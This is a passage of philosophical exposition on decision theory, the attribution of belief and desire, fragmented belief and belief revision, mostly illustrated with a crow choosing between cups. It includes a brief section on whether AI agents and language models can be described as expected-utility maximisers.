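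A behaviourist could answer that the two motives lead to different choices in other circumstances. If the grandmother lost her fortune, the greedy Hans would stop visiting and the fond one wouldn't. The behaviourist can then distinguish the motives by what Hans would do, without treating either as a hidden cause. But we might still ask why Hans has one set of dispositions and not the other, and a real state of greed or fondness seems to explain this better than a longer list of his possible choices.

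The dispute also depends on what we use decision theory for. Okasha argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing behaviour, but that we need the behaviouristic one to say how people ought to choose. One consideration in favour of the second claim is that the axioms alone don't require someone to maximise expected utility if utility is an independent measure of how strongly she wants things. The theorems show that someone who satisfies the axioms maximises the expected value of numbers constructed from her preferences. Those numbers might, for instance, be the square roots of the independent utilities, in which case she could satisfy every axiom without maximising the expected value of the independent ones.

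Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want to explain choices by ordinary beliefs and desires should take the preferences in decision models to be about behaviour. On this approach, beliefs and desires can be real, but they explain preferences from outside the model.

### When any behaviour maximises something

Redescribing outcomes can save a good explanation when a creature appears to violate the axioms, but it can also make the claim that the creature maximises expected utility empty. Suppose that every day the crow watches the keeper put food under the left cup and then lifts the right cup. We could say that the crow is acting against its own interests, or that it assigns a utility of 20 to lifting the cup without the food and is therefore maximising expected utility.

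Any creature can be described as maximising expected utility. We include everything it does in the description of the outcome, then give a utility of 1 to the history in which it does what it actually did and 0 to every other history. Its actions then have the highest possible utility, whatever they were. The same method works for a stone. If "acts as if maximising expected utility" allows utilities of this kind, it is true of everything, and we learn nothing about the crow from it.

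Less extreme examples raise the same problem. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though the saving and the drive are the same. Some drivers go three miles out of their way for cheaper petrol and spend more on the detour than they save. We could say that these people greatly enjoy a bargain, and that a fifth off the price of groceries is a better bargain than ten dollars off a computer. But if we count every bias, habit and impulse as part of utility, then utility is just whatever is left of preference once we take out belief, and we could no longer say that temptation had made someone act against what she most wanted.

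Grüne identifies another problem with describing outcomes too finely. If an outcome includes every detail of the situation, a preference between two outcomes explains only exact repetitions of the same choice. Knowing that the crow preferred this nut, under this cup, on this Tuesday, doesn't help us predict what it will do on Wednesday. To predict its behaviour, we need preferences between more general things, such as food and no food. Grüne links specific preferences to general ones through the agent's beliefs about causes.

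The claim that someone acts as if maximising expected utility has content if we fix the description of the outcomes before we look at her choices. If outcomes are described as sums of money, no utilities fit the usual answers to Allais's questions, so the claim can fail. Redescriptions can also be tested, provided that we use the same utilities in new cases. Suppose we explain someone's choice of the certain 2,400 pounds by giving "nothing, with regret" a utility of −1,000. We then offer her a safer version of lottery A, with a 0.33 chance of 2,500, a 0.665 chance of 2,400 and a 0.005 chance of nothing. On our explanation, its expected utility is 825 + 1,596 − 5 = 2,416, so she should take it. If she still insists on the certain 2,400, the utility of "nothing, with regret" would have to be below −4,200, and our original explanation was wrong. We could keep revising the figure to fit her choices,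 but each revision would give us less reason to believe the explanation.

### AI agents and fitted utilities

Some writers on AI safety use arguments like the money pump to predict what advanced systems will be like. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* that an agent that doesn't behave as if it had consistent utilities will sometimes lose out by its own standards. So we should expect a system that avoids such losses to look like an expected-utility maximiser.

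Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that we can predict very little about a system from the fact that it acts as if maximising expected utility. If utilities can apply to whole histories of the world, even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function. Predicting that a system will pursue goals requires a further assumption about which utilities it is likely to have.

*There Are No Coherence Theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) questions whether an agent must act as if maximising expected utility to avoid exploitation. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid losses by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. For example, a crow that gave up food with an extra nut for a safe roost would then refuse to trade the roost for the food alone. The crow would avoid exploitation even though no single utility function represents its preferences.

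In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) fitted utilities to language models' choices between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes. The fit was better for more capable models, and in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. Unlike the twitching robot's utility function, these results are evidence of consistency across many choices.

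When a model has to pick one of two outcomes, its answer can't directly show that it has no preference. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that small changes in how they presented survey questions could alter models' apparent preferences. Even if a set of utilities fits a model's answers perfectly, the fit doesn't show whether anything like those utilities causes the answers.

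## How beliefs, questions and preferences constrain one another at one time

Philosophers use "holism" for two claims about the mind. Holism about attribution is the claim that an observer can't work out from a creature's behaviour what it believes without assuming something about what it wants, or what it wants without assuming something about what it believes. Holism about coherence is the claim that a creature's beliefs and preferences have to fit together, so having some rules out having others. A creature could have coherent beliefs that no observer could identify, so the two claims need separate arguments.

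### What one choice reveals

Suppose the keeper lets the crow either lift the left cup or leave for insects, and it lifts the left cup. If finding food is worth 10 and finding none is worth 0, this choice fits a credence of 0.6 in "left" with insects worth 3, because 6 is more than 3. It also fits a credence of 0.2 with insects worth 1, because 2 is more than 1. The choice shows only that ten times the crow's credence is at least the value of the insects.

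Further choices can tell the two descriptions apart, if the keeper picks the right ones.

| Further choice | Credence 0.6, insects worth 3 | Credence 0.2, insects worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right cup or insects | Right cup (4 against 3) | Right cup (8 against 1) |
| Left cup or right cup | Left cup (6 against 4) | Right cup (8 against 2) |
| Insects or a 0.2 chance of food | Insects (3 against 2) | The chance of food (2 against 1) |

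The first of these doesn't help. The other two do, but each depends on a further assumption about the crow. If the crow prefers the right cup to the left, the keeper can conclude that it thinks the food is probably on the right, but only if he makes Savage's assumption that food is worth the same on both sides. To offer a 0.2 chance of food, he might use a dispenser that releases food on one press in five, but he then has to assume that the crow has learned how often it does so. He can test these assumptions with more choices, which will depend on assumptions of their own. So he can use the crow's behaviour to test a whole description of what it believes and wants, but never one belief by itself.

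The rival descriptions don't have to involve food, since the crow might simply enjoy tipping over cups. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, points out that any disposition to act fits a desire for one thing and a belief that the act will bring it about, but fits equally well a desire for something else and a belief that the act will bring about that instead.

### Charity and rationality

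Donald Davidson faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when he asked how someone could interpret a speaker of a completely unknown language. Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on what it means and on what she believes, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, the interpreter should assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, by the interpreter's own standards, and work out the meanings on that basis. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, attributes to David Lewis the related idea that the correct interpretation of someone's total theory is the admissible one that comes closest to making it true.

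If the food is on the left, charity favours the description on which the crow's credence in "left" is 0.6. But if the crow had no way of knowing where the food was, or if the keeper tricked it, attributing the belief that fits the crow's evidence would be more sensible, even if that belief is false.

Lewis's own theory takes account of evidence. He imagined an ordinary man called Karl and asked how all the physical facts about him could determine what he believes and desires. As Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation*, Lewis thought that our everyday understanding of people defines belief and desire by their roles, and that these are mainly rational. On this view, Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever states come close enough to playing those roles.

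Lewis's *principles of fit* describe these roles. Beliefs and desires that make raising a hand a good idea typically cause an intention to raise it, and that intention typically causes the hand to go up. Round things typically cause the experience of seeing something round, which typically adds a belief that something round is there. Lewis's *principles of humanity* favour beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone in Karl's position.

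The keeper can also use what the crow has seen to decide between his two descriptions of it. If the crow has found food under the left cup in six of every ten trials, a credence of 0.6 fits that record and a credence of 0.2 doesn't. This evidence doesn't depend on how much the crow likes insects.

Elliott emphasises that Lewis required only "near-enough" rationality. Karl can make mistakes in logic and arithmetic, and presumably make Allais's choices, without ceasing to have beliefs and desires. Lewis also often treated the whole system of belief and desire as the unit that has content. He compared assigning contents to mental states with assigning numbers to temperatures. The contents help us keep track of what causes what in Karl's mind, as the numbers do for which things are hotter. On this view, a single belief may not have a causal role that we can describe separately from the rest.

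### Causal links to the world

Stalnaker's earlier book *Inquiry* (1984) defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if p and your other beliefs were true. To desire p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about p if your beliefs were true. These definitions leave the original problem unsolved, because we can change the attributed beliefs and desires together and still predict the same choice. For example, we could say the crow prefers an empty cup to food, with utilities of 10 and 0, and that its credence in "left" is 0.4. Lifting the left cup is then worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, the right cup 4 and the insects 3, as in the original example.

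To rule out such descriptions, Stalnaker adds a condition about causes. A state *indicates* p if, in optimal conditions, the creature would be in that state only because p was the case. To believe p, the creature must have the right dispositions and also be in a state that indicates p. Suppose that, when nothing interferes with its sight or memory, the crow gets into a certain state only because food has gone under the left cup. Then that state can be a belief that the food is on the left, but not a belief that it is on the right. The crow can still be wrong when conditions are not optimal, for example if the keeper tricks it into the same state by palming the food.

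Many states indicate things without being beliefs. The temperature of a pavement, for example, indicates the temperature of the air above it. Stalnaker excludes these cases by requiring a link to action, but Speaks argues that this isn't enough. He imagines a bald baseball player running towards the outfield fence with his glove out. A state of the player's brain indicates that the ball will land near the fence. In fact the ball is about to hit him, and its reflection on his scalp indicates this. We would say he believes the ball will land near the fence and wants to catch it. But Stalnaker's conditions also allow us to say that he believes the ball is about to hit his head and wants it to hit him while he runs towards the fence.

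One solution would be to require that the state indicating p also cause the action. The reflection doesn't make the player run, so it would no longer count as a belief. Speaks replies with the example of a person who feels hot and looks for air conditioning. Her skin temperature indicates that the air is at exactly 97.6°F and helps cause her search, but she has no belief about the exact temperature. This is a good objection to defining belief by one causal link and one disposition. It has less force against Lewis's theory, because her skin temperature doesn't combine with her other beliefs as a belief about the air temperature would. If someone offered her a prize for guessing the air temperature, she couldn't use her skin temperature to work out the answer.

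### Karl in a bubble

*Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) develops a more serious problem, which Lewis sketched in 1984. Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end to send the notes into the air and catch them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and thinks this will work. Another possible explanation is that Karl thinks he lives in a bubble a few hundred miles across, outside which nature behaves quite differently. He gives almost no credence to living in a normal world and doesn't care whether he is rich in one, but he wants to be rich in a bubble world, so he hits the seesaw.

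The same thing could be true of the crow. On the ordinary description, it has credences of 0.6 and 0.4 that it is in a normal world with the food on the left or on the right, respectively. We can move both credences, along with the utilities of 10, 3 and 0, to the matching bubble worlds. The three options still have expected utilities of 6, 4 and 3. Seeing more choices wouldn't help the keeper tell the two descriptions apart, because the bubble includes everything the crow can perceive or do.

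Williams shows that Lewis's sketch works on one theory of practical rationality but fails on the one Lewis accepted. Williams thinks more general versions of the argument can avoid this difficulty. He also accepts that some indeterminacy is harmless. It may not matter if nothing settles whether the crow's credence is 0.6 or 0.601, but it matters a great deal if nothing settles whether Karl has ordinary beliefs about the world beyond the horizon.

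Lewis answered that some contents are more eligible than others to be what a person is thinking about, and that the correct interpretation favours them. Williams, in his 2020 book *The Metaphysics of Representation*, relies on rationality instead. In a review, Pautz summarises the book's basic theory as the view that the correct assignment of beliefs and desires is the one that best rationalises the agent, given her perceptual evidence and her dispositions to act. A rational agent in this sense has beliefs that are justified by her evidence as well as consistent. Nothing Karl has seen justifies a belief that nature behaves strangely a thousand miles away, so the ordinary description is correct.

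This reply deals with the bubble, but it makes some real mistakes hard to attribute. Suppose a gambler bets on red after a run of blacks. He may believe that red is due, or he may know the odds and enjoy betting against a run. Usually, something else he says or does would show which is true. But if all his dispositions fitted both descriptions, the theory would favour the one on which he knows the odds, and we might still think he could believe that red is due.

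Siantonas (2023) proposes instead that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent best disposed to know things. This also rules out the bubble interpretation, because Karl doesn't live in a bubble and so can't know that he does. He can, however, know that hitting the seesaw will get him the money.

### Coherence between questions

Hoek requires the beliefs that an observer attributes to a creature to meet only two coherence conditions, both weaker than logical omniscience.

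The first, *Harmonic Parts*, combines the two rules that Kipper and colleagues criticise. Under this principle, someone believes about each part of a question exactly what follows from her view of the whole. Suppose you believe that Beth's house number is 22 but are unsure whether she lives at 22 Broad Street or 22 High Street. You then can't have a settled view about which street she lives on, because that would also settle your view about her address.

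The second condition, *Non-Absurdity*, is that a rational agent doesn't believe the contradictory answer to the trivial question, whose single cell contains every world. Together with Harmonic Parts, this rules out contradictory views of every question, because the trivial question is part of every question. Suppose the crow believed, as answers to the food question, both that the food was on the left and that it was not. Its overall view of that question would then contain no cells. By Harmonic Parts, it would also believe the contradictory answer to the trivial question, which Non-Absurdity forbids.

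The two conditions also connect beliefs about different matters. Hoek points out that if you have a view about how old Alice and Bob are, and another about how old Bob and Carmen are, the two must agree about Bob. Suppose you believe that Alice is 40 and is two years older than Bob, and that Carmen is three years older than Bob. Your view about Alice and Bob implies that Bob is 38. His age is also part of the question about Bob and Carmen, so your view of that question must include it, and you therefore believe that Carmen is 41. Your belief about Alice's age has fixed your belief about Carmen's, even though "How old is Alice?" and "How old is Carmen?" have no part in common except the trivial question.

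This connection depends entirely on your beliefs about Bob. If you knew only the differences in age, neither view would settle how old he was, and Harmonic Parts wouldn't require you to realise that Carmen is a year older than Alice. Hoek calls the structure a *web of questions*. Beliefs in the web can affect each other through long chains of overlapping questions, even though the believer doesn't combine them all into one picture.

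The theory therefore allows some inconsistent beliefs. In one of Hoek's examples, someone believes that Hob is taller than Nob, that Nob is taller than Cob and that Cob is taller than Hob. Each belief answers a question about two people's heights. Any two of the questions overlap, but the beliefs don't conflict about the height of any one person. Hoek compares this to a drawing of an impossible triangle, in which every corner looks fine by itself.

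However, the example works only because heights vary continuously. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carmen are children, and you know that each of them is 5, 6 or 7. You believe that Alice is older than Bob, that Bob is older than Carmen and that Carmen is older than Alice. The first belief implies that Bob is 5 or 6, and the second implies that he is 6 or 7, so he must be 6 and Carmen must be 5. But the third belief implies that Carmen is 6 or 7. The two conditions together rule out this combination of beliefs.

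They would also rule it out if the ages ranged from 1 to 100, though the same reasoning would then take dozens of steps. Hoek holds that believing the parts of something you already believe takes no extra thought. This is plausible for Beth's street, but much less plausible for dozens of steps around a circle. His conditions are weaker than logical omniscience, but they can still require a person to notice more than ordinary people do.

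### Fragmented beliefs

Another way to allow for inconsistency is to say that different bodies of belief guide different acts. Lewis and Stalnaker developed this view, called *fragmentation*, in the 1980s. Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer, and Yalcin suggests it is more like an atlas.

Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, discusses an example Lewis gave from his own life. Lewis once believed that the railway in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. On Egan's account, Lewis had two maps. The one he used on the train showed the railway and the street both running north–south, and the one he used on Nassau Street showed them both running east–west.

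To model this, we replace the single set L with several sets of worlds, each paired with the conditions in which it guides action. For instance, a crow might lift the left cup whenever it flies down from its perch and the right cup whenever it walks up. We could give it the set {w₁, w₂} for approaches from the perch and {w₃, w₄} for approaches along the ground. The beliefs given by each set are consistent and closed under entailment, but the crow's beliefs taken together are neither.

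Egan argues that a single, inconsistent body of belief wouldn't explain what Lewis did, though it may seem a simpler model. Lewis acted on one consistent picture of Princeton in some situations and on a different consistent picture in others. He didn't behave as if Princeton had an impossible geography, and it isn't clear what that would involve.

Egan's other examples don't involve contradictory beliefs. Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she says yes at once. A low credence in "Gretl" would explain her first response and a high one would explain her second, but no single credence explains both. Tom's failure to think of "dreamt" is a similar case. In another example, someone's television goes off in a power cut, so he goes upstairs to check his email on his computer. He knows that the computer needs electricity,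 but he doesn't use this knowledge when deciding what to do.

Circumstances alone can't determine which fragment is in use. Stalnaker describes a chess player who plays very well but gives terrible advice, and Egan imagines him doing both at the same time. We therefore have to say which task each fragment guides. Elga and Rayo do this with *access tables*, which list the information available to someone in each of several conditions. Yalcin's separate belief states for different questions can serve the same purpose.

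Fragmentation isn't always a defect. Egan argues that someone with an unreliable way of forming beliefs may do better to keep the resulting beliefs separate from her others, so that they don't mislead her everywhere. He also suggests that a philosophy student who becomes convinced there is no causation might reasonably let this belief guide what she says in a seminar, but not how she plays billiards.

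Hoek objects that fragments don't constrain one another. If we learn that someone believes p, we normally expect her not to believe the opposite, and we use this expectation to predict what she will do. But if she is fragmented, she may believe the opposite in another fragment, and she could switch to that fragment within minutes. Hoek thinks it would be arbitrary to require any two fragments to be consistent with each other, because we could just as well require it of any four or five. He describes his own theory as Yalcin's plus the constraints between questions that fragmentation leaves out.

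An access table can answer part of this complaint, because it specifies when the person will switch. But, as Egan recognises, we can make a table fit anything if its conditions are specific enough. If the crow lifts the left cup on Monday and the right cup on Tuesday, we could give it one fragment for each day, but this would only redescribe what it did. Elga and Rayo therefore say that the conditions must not be too specific, but Egan regards finding the right limits as an urgent open problem. This problem makes holism about attribution worse, since an observer who can't explain a choice by adjusting the crow's beliefs or preferences can add another fragment instead.

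Lewis's case could be used to test Hoek's theory against Egan's. Hoek's conditions allow all three of Lewis's beliefs, because "Which way does the railway run?", "Which way does Nassau Street run?" and "Are they parallel?" have no part in common except the trivial question. But they allow Lewis only one view about which way Nassau Street runs. So Hoek's theory predicts that Lewis would have said east–west if asked about the street on the train, whereas Egan's model predicts north–south, because that is the direction on the map for the train. The chess player is a harder case for Hoek, because if he played one move and at the same moment sincerely advised a classmate in the same position to play another, he would seem to have two answers to the question of which move was best.

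### How the three parts fit together

Preferences can guide a choice only between live alternatives. Starr's choice rule ensures this by ranking only propositions that consist of live worlds. Jeffrey's formula has a similar effect because it divides by a proposition's probability, so the desirability of a proposition with credence 0 is undefined. A crow that saw the keeper put the food under the left cup may wish it were under the right one, but that wish gives the crow no reason to lift the right cup.

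If the worlds also specify what the crow does, its preferences place a condition on L. The crow can use its preferences to choose between lifting the left cup and leaving only if it lifts the cup in at least one live world and leaves in at least one other. If it had already ruled out every world in which it leaves, it would have nothing to compare with lifting the cup.

The question must also be fine enough for the choice. For a crow that has ruled out some worlds, the question is fine enough if, within each cell, each option has the same utility in every live world. How fine the question must be therefore depends on both L and the crow's preferences. The table compares a crow that values all food at 10 with one that values food at 15 when the lid is red and at 10 when it is blue.

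| Live worlds | Value of food | Coarsest question that is fine enough |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 10 with either lid | Where is the food? |
| w₁ and w₂ (food left) | 10 with either lid | The trivial question |
| All four | 15 if red, 10 if blue | Where is the food, and what colour is the lid? |
| w₁ and w₂ (food left) | 15 if red, 10 if blue | What colour is the lid? |

This constraint is holistic because whether the food question is fine enough depends on the rest of the crow's mental state. The question is finer than necessary for the crow in the second row and too coarse for the crow in the third.

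A constraint of this kind can help an observer who is unsure about the crow's beliefs and preferences. Suppose the crow can see the lid, and can only lift the left cup or leave for insects worth 3. It lifts the cup when the lid is red and leaves when the lid is blue. One explanation is that it treats the lid as a sign of where the food is, with a credence in "left" of 0.6 when the lid is red and 0.2 when it is blue. If food is worth 10, lifting the cup is worth 6 when the lid is red and 2 when it is blue. Another explanation is that its credence is 0.6 either way, but food is worth 10 to it when the lid is red and only 4 when it is blue, so lifting the cup is worth 6 or 2.4. The keeper can't tell from these choices which explanation is right. But both explanations require the crow to distinguish red lids from blue ones, so he has learned something about its question before he knows what it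 believes or wants.

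## How the state changes with learning, new questions and new preferences

A state of mind can change in any of its three parts. Learning removes worlds from L, posing a new question changes Q, and coming to want different things changes ≽. A creature can also discover possibilities that weren't in its space of worlds, which affects all three parts. The standard account of learning is the most precise, and much of the work on the other changes starts from it.

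### Learning and conditionalisation

Suppose the crow can smell the left cup before it chooses. The crow has a 0.9 chance of picking up a scent if the food is on the left, and a 0.2 chance if the food is on the right, because smells drift. Its credence that the food is on the left is 0.6, so it should divide its credence as follows.

| | Scent | No scent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food left | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
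| Food right | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1 |

The crow smells food, and so rules out every world without a scent. The remaining credences, 0.54 and 0.08, add up to only 0.62. Dividing each by 0.62 makes them add up to 1 again, and gives a credence of about 0.87 in "left" and 0.13 in "right". This is *conditionalisation*. In general, a creature that learns E changes its credence in p to

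P(p | E) = P(p and E) / P(E).

The credences of the worlds that remain possible keep their old ratios. If the crow had smelled nothing, its credence in "left" would have fallen to 0.06/0.38, or about 0.16, and it would have lifted the right cup. Food is worth 10 to the crow in both cases, so only its credences have changed.

The rule assumes that the crow becomes certain of what it learns. Richard Jeffrey generalised it to cases such as a faint whiff that leaves the crow only 0.8 confident that there is a scent. Its new credence in "left" is then the average of 0.87 and 0.16, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, which is about 0.73. Because the crow never became certain of the scent, it can later change its mind about it. This partly answers Roorda's complaint that someone who conditionalises can never give up a certainty.

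### Arguments for the rule

A crow could respond to the scent differently, for example by moving to 0.7. In 1973 Paul Teller published David Lewis's argument that this would be a mistake, which is related to the money pump. Suppose the keeper knows that the crow will move to 0.7 if it smells food, and that it accepts any bet it considers fair. He offers it three bets.

| Bet | Scent, food left | Scent, food right | No scent |
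|---|---|---|---|
| Now: the crow pays 8.71 for a prize of 10 if the food is on the left, with a refund if there is no scent | +1.29 | −8.71 | 0 |
| Now: the crow pays 1.06 for a prize of 1.71 if there is a scent | +0.65 | +0.65 | −1.06 |
| After a scent: the crow sells the first bet back for 7 | −3 | +7 | 0 |
| Total | −1.06 | −1.06 | −1.06 |

The first bet is fair by the crow's present credences, because its credence in "left" given a scent is 0.87. The second is fair because its credence in a scent is 0.62. The third will be fair by its later credence of 0.7. Yet the crow loses 1.06 whatever happens. If it planned to move to 0.95 instead, the keeper could reverse the bets and again guarantee a loss. Brian Skyrms later showed that nobody can use such bets to guarantee a loss for a creature that plans to conditionalise.

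David Christensen questioned in 1991 whether such a loss is a sign of irrationality. If a married couple disagree about how probable something is, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from them by betting with each separately, but we don't conclude that spouses must have the same credences. So the argument needs a further reason why the crow's credences before and after the scent should fit together when two people's need not.

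A second argument replaces money with accuracy. We can measure the inaccuracy of a credence c in "left" as (1 − c)² if the food is on the left and c² if it is on the right. Before smelling the cup, the crow can ask how inaccurate it should expect to be if it responds to a scent by adopting a credence of q. The scent cases contribute

0.54(1 − q)² + 0.08q².

This is about 0.115 if the crow keeps its credence of 0.6, 0.088 if it moves to 0.7 and 0.074 if it moves to 0.95. The minimum is 0.070, at q = 0.54/0.62, the value that conditionalisation gives. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace (2006) prove a general version of this result in *Justifying Conditionalization*. It holds for any measure on which a creature with probabilistic credences always expects those credences to be more accurate than any others.

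Both arguments assume that the crow will learn the complete answer to a question it can specify beforehand, here "Is there a scent?" They don't apply directly to a crow that might miss a faint scent without realising it. More importantly, both evaluate the crow's response by the credences it has *before* it smells the cup. They show that it should plan to conditionalise, but not that it would be irrational if it did not follow the plan afterwards.

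### Evidence that contradicts every live world

Conditionalisation fails when the crow learns something it had ruled out. Suppose it saw the keeper put the food under the left cup and saw a red lid, so its only live world is w₁. The keeper then lifts the left cup, and there is nothing under it. If the crow removed the worlds that conflict with this, it would have no live worlds left and would believe every proposition. The formula for credences fails too, because it divides by the probability of the evidence, which was 0.

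Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson (1985) gave axioms for such cases in *On the Logic of Theory Change*. The axioms require a creature to accept the new evidence, stay consistent if the evidence is itself consistent, and otherwise give up as little as possible. In 1988 Adam Grove showed that we can represent creatures that meet these axioms by an order of *fallback worlds*. The live worlds come first, followed by those the creature would turn to next. When the creature learns E, its new live worlds are the earliest ones where E is true.

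For example, the crow's order might be w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄. When it finds that the left cup is empty, it moves to w₃, so it concludes that the food is on the right and still believes that the lid is red. If w₄ had come before w₃, it would have concluded that the food was on the right and the lid was blue. Two crows with the same beliefs can therefore respond differently to the same surprise. Neither the set L nor credences confined to L can explain the difference.

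If the evidence is compatible with what the crow believes, the fallback worlds make no difference, and its new live worlds are the old ones in which the evidence is true. Jovićević proves a similar result for beliefs that are best guesses, provided that the evidence is an answer to the question the person is considering. In his example of a marble drawn from an urn, a believer with a caution level of 1.5 thinks that the marble is blue or green. If she learns that it isn't blue, she will think it is green, because green is twice as likely as red. But if she learns that it is red or yellow, her old guess is ruled out and she has to form a new one from the probabilities. To guess red, she would need it to be more than 1.5 times as likely as yellow. It is exactly 1.5 times as likely, so she has no opinion about which it is.

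The 1985 axioms don't specify how the fallback order itself should change, so they put few constraints on what the creature should believe after a second surprise. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory fills this gap with a number for each world, measuring how firmly the creature disbelieves it, and a rule for updating the numbers. The axioms also require the crow to accept whatever it seems to learn, even when it might do better to doubt its eyes, such as when it glimpses an empty cup through a scratched window.

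### Deduction as posing questions

On Hoek's theory, a creature can learn from deduction, because drawing a conclusion often means asking a new question. If it already believed everything that follows from its beliefs, it would have nothing to gain from reasoning.

Suppose the crow believes that the lid is red, which answers the question "What colour is the lid?" It also believes that the food and the lid match, which answers the question "Do the food and the lid match?" They match if the lid is red and the food is on the left, or if the lid is blue and the food is on the right. Together, the two beliefs imply that the food is on the left. But the crow need not have drawn this conclusion, because neither question is part of the other.

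The crow now poses the four-cell question, "Where is the food, and what colour is the lid?" Hoek represents this by adding the trivial answer to that question, which contains all four cells and so rules nothing out. He defines the updated state as the smallest set of beliefs that contains the old ones and the new one and obeys his rules about parts. Both of the crow's earlier questions are parts of the four-cell question, so its view of the larger question must include both beliefs, which together leave only w₁. "Where is the food?" is also part of the four-cell question, so the crow now believes that the food is on the left.

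Hoek compares this to Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates leads an enslaved boy to a result in geometry by asking him a series of questions. The boy needed no new measurements, but he couldn't have found the result without the questions.

Stalnaker suggested a rival view, that we reason by putting together beliefs from separate fragments. Hoek objects that this can't explain why some deductions are harder than others. Someone who believes the nine axioms for the natural numbers in separate fragments needs eight steps to join them, whether the conclusion is that multiplication gives the same result in either order or Fermat's Last Theorem. Yet proving the result about multiplication is an exercise, while mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

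His own account identifies three obstacles. Some questions require concepts that the thinker lacks, and others are too big. His example of size is London taxi drivers, who spend three or four years learning the city's streets and whose posterior hippocampus grows measurably as they do. This suggests that combining many small maps into a large one uses resources in the brain. The third obstacle is that a good question can be hard to find even if it is small and familiar. In a puzzle he takes from psychology, Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married person? In a survey by Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich, 86 per cent of people answered that they couldn't tell. But the answer is yes, because if Kate is married, then unmarried Jack is looking at her, and if she is unmarried, then she is looking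 at George, who is married. This is easy to see once you ask whether Kate is married, even though you don't need to know the answer to that question.

The account doesn't cover every deduction. Hoek accepts that posing questions doesn't represent proof by contradiction, where we suppose something temporarily and then reject it. Deduction can also reveal that our beliefs conflict, so we have to give one up. The theory also can't explain how Chip works out that his security code is prime, because it implies that he believed this as soon as he knew the code.

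Thinkers can't pose every question, so it would help to know which ones are worth posing. In *Rationality without representation*, Perez Carballo (2011) proposes that changes in the hypotheses we consider can be better or worse, and that a rational change maximises expected epistemic utility, meaning the value of the resulting state as a state of belief. For the crow, we can also calculate a question's practical value. Learning the lid's colour raises the expected utility of the crow's choice from 6 to 10 if the lid always matches the food, but doesn't raise it if the two are unrelated.

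### Which beliefs survive a change of question

On Hoek's theory, posing a new question adds beliefs, and the old ones survive unless the question exposes a conflict. Guesses are less stable. In the urn case, making the question coarser can change the guess from "blue" to "not blue", and making it finer can do the reverse. Jovićević looks for conditions under which guesses survive a change of question.

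If the new question splits only the rival answers, you can keep your guess. Suppose the question is whether the marble is in the group "blue or green" or the group "red or yellow", and you think it is blue or green. If you then treat red and yellow as separate answers, you should still think it is blue or green, because neither red nor yellow can be more probable than the two together. But if the new question splits your own answer, your guess may have to change. Someone might think the marble isn't blue because the other colours have a total probability of 0.55. Once we separate these colours, each is less probable than blue.

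The corresponding condition for coarser questions fails, because combining several improbable alternatives to your guess can produce a probable one. But Jovićević shows that if the new question doesn't combine any of the answers you had rejected, you won't come to believe the opposite of your old guess. For example, suppose you think the marble is blue, and the question changes so that blue and yellow count as one answer. That answer has a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.30 for green and 0.15 for red, so at the lowest level of caution you now think the marble is blue or yellow. You no longer believe that it is blue, but you haven't come to believe that it isn't.

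In all these cases, the person's credences stay the same. A person who changes her guess because the question changed hasn't learned or forgotten anything, but an observer who saw only her answers could easily think she had received new evidence.

### Possibilities the creature had not considered

So far, the crow's space has always included the relevant worlds, even if the crow didn't distinguish them. King William III, by contrast, had no concept of nuclear war, so his space didn't include worlds with nuclear wars. He believed that England could avoid war with France. On Hoek's theory, he would only have had to pose one more question, about nuclear war and other kinds of war, to reach the belief that England could avoid nuclear war, but he couldn't pose it without the concept. Economists and philosophers call gaining such possibilities *awareness growth*.

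Conditionalisation doesn't apply here because a creature can only conditionalise on a proposition it already has a credence in, and William had no credence in anything involving nuclear weapons. We could give him one in our model, but it would describe our knowledge better than his.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* that when a creature becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratios between its credences in the old ones should stay the same. Suppose the keeper brings out a third cup, and the crow realises that the food might be under it. If the crow gives this possibility a credence of 0.2, it should divide the other 0.8 in the old ratio of 3 to 2, giving 0.48 to "left" and 0.32 to "right". This is like conditionalisation in reverse, because ruling out the third cup would restore the original 0.6 and 0.4.

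In William's case, the new possibilities split an old one. If his credence in war with France was 0.3, the rule requires his new credences in nuclear and non-nuclear war with France to add up to 0.3. The rule doesn't determine how he should divide the 0.3 between them, or how much credence the crow should give the third cup.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) give counterexamples in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. In one, you see your partner, who said she would be working late, enter your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, a possibility you hadn't thought of. This should make an affair less likely compared with mere friendship, so the ratio of the two probabilities should change.

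Similarly, if William understood what nuclear weapons do, he might conclude that neither side would dare to start a war, and lower his credence in war of any kind to below 0.3.

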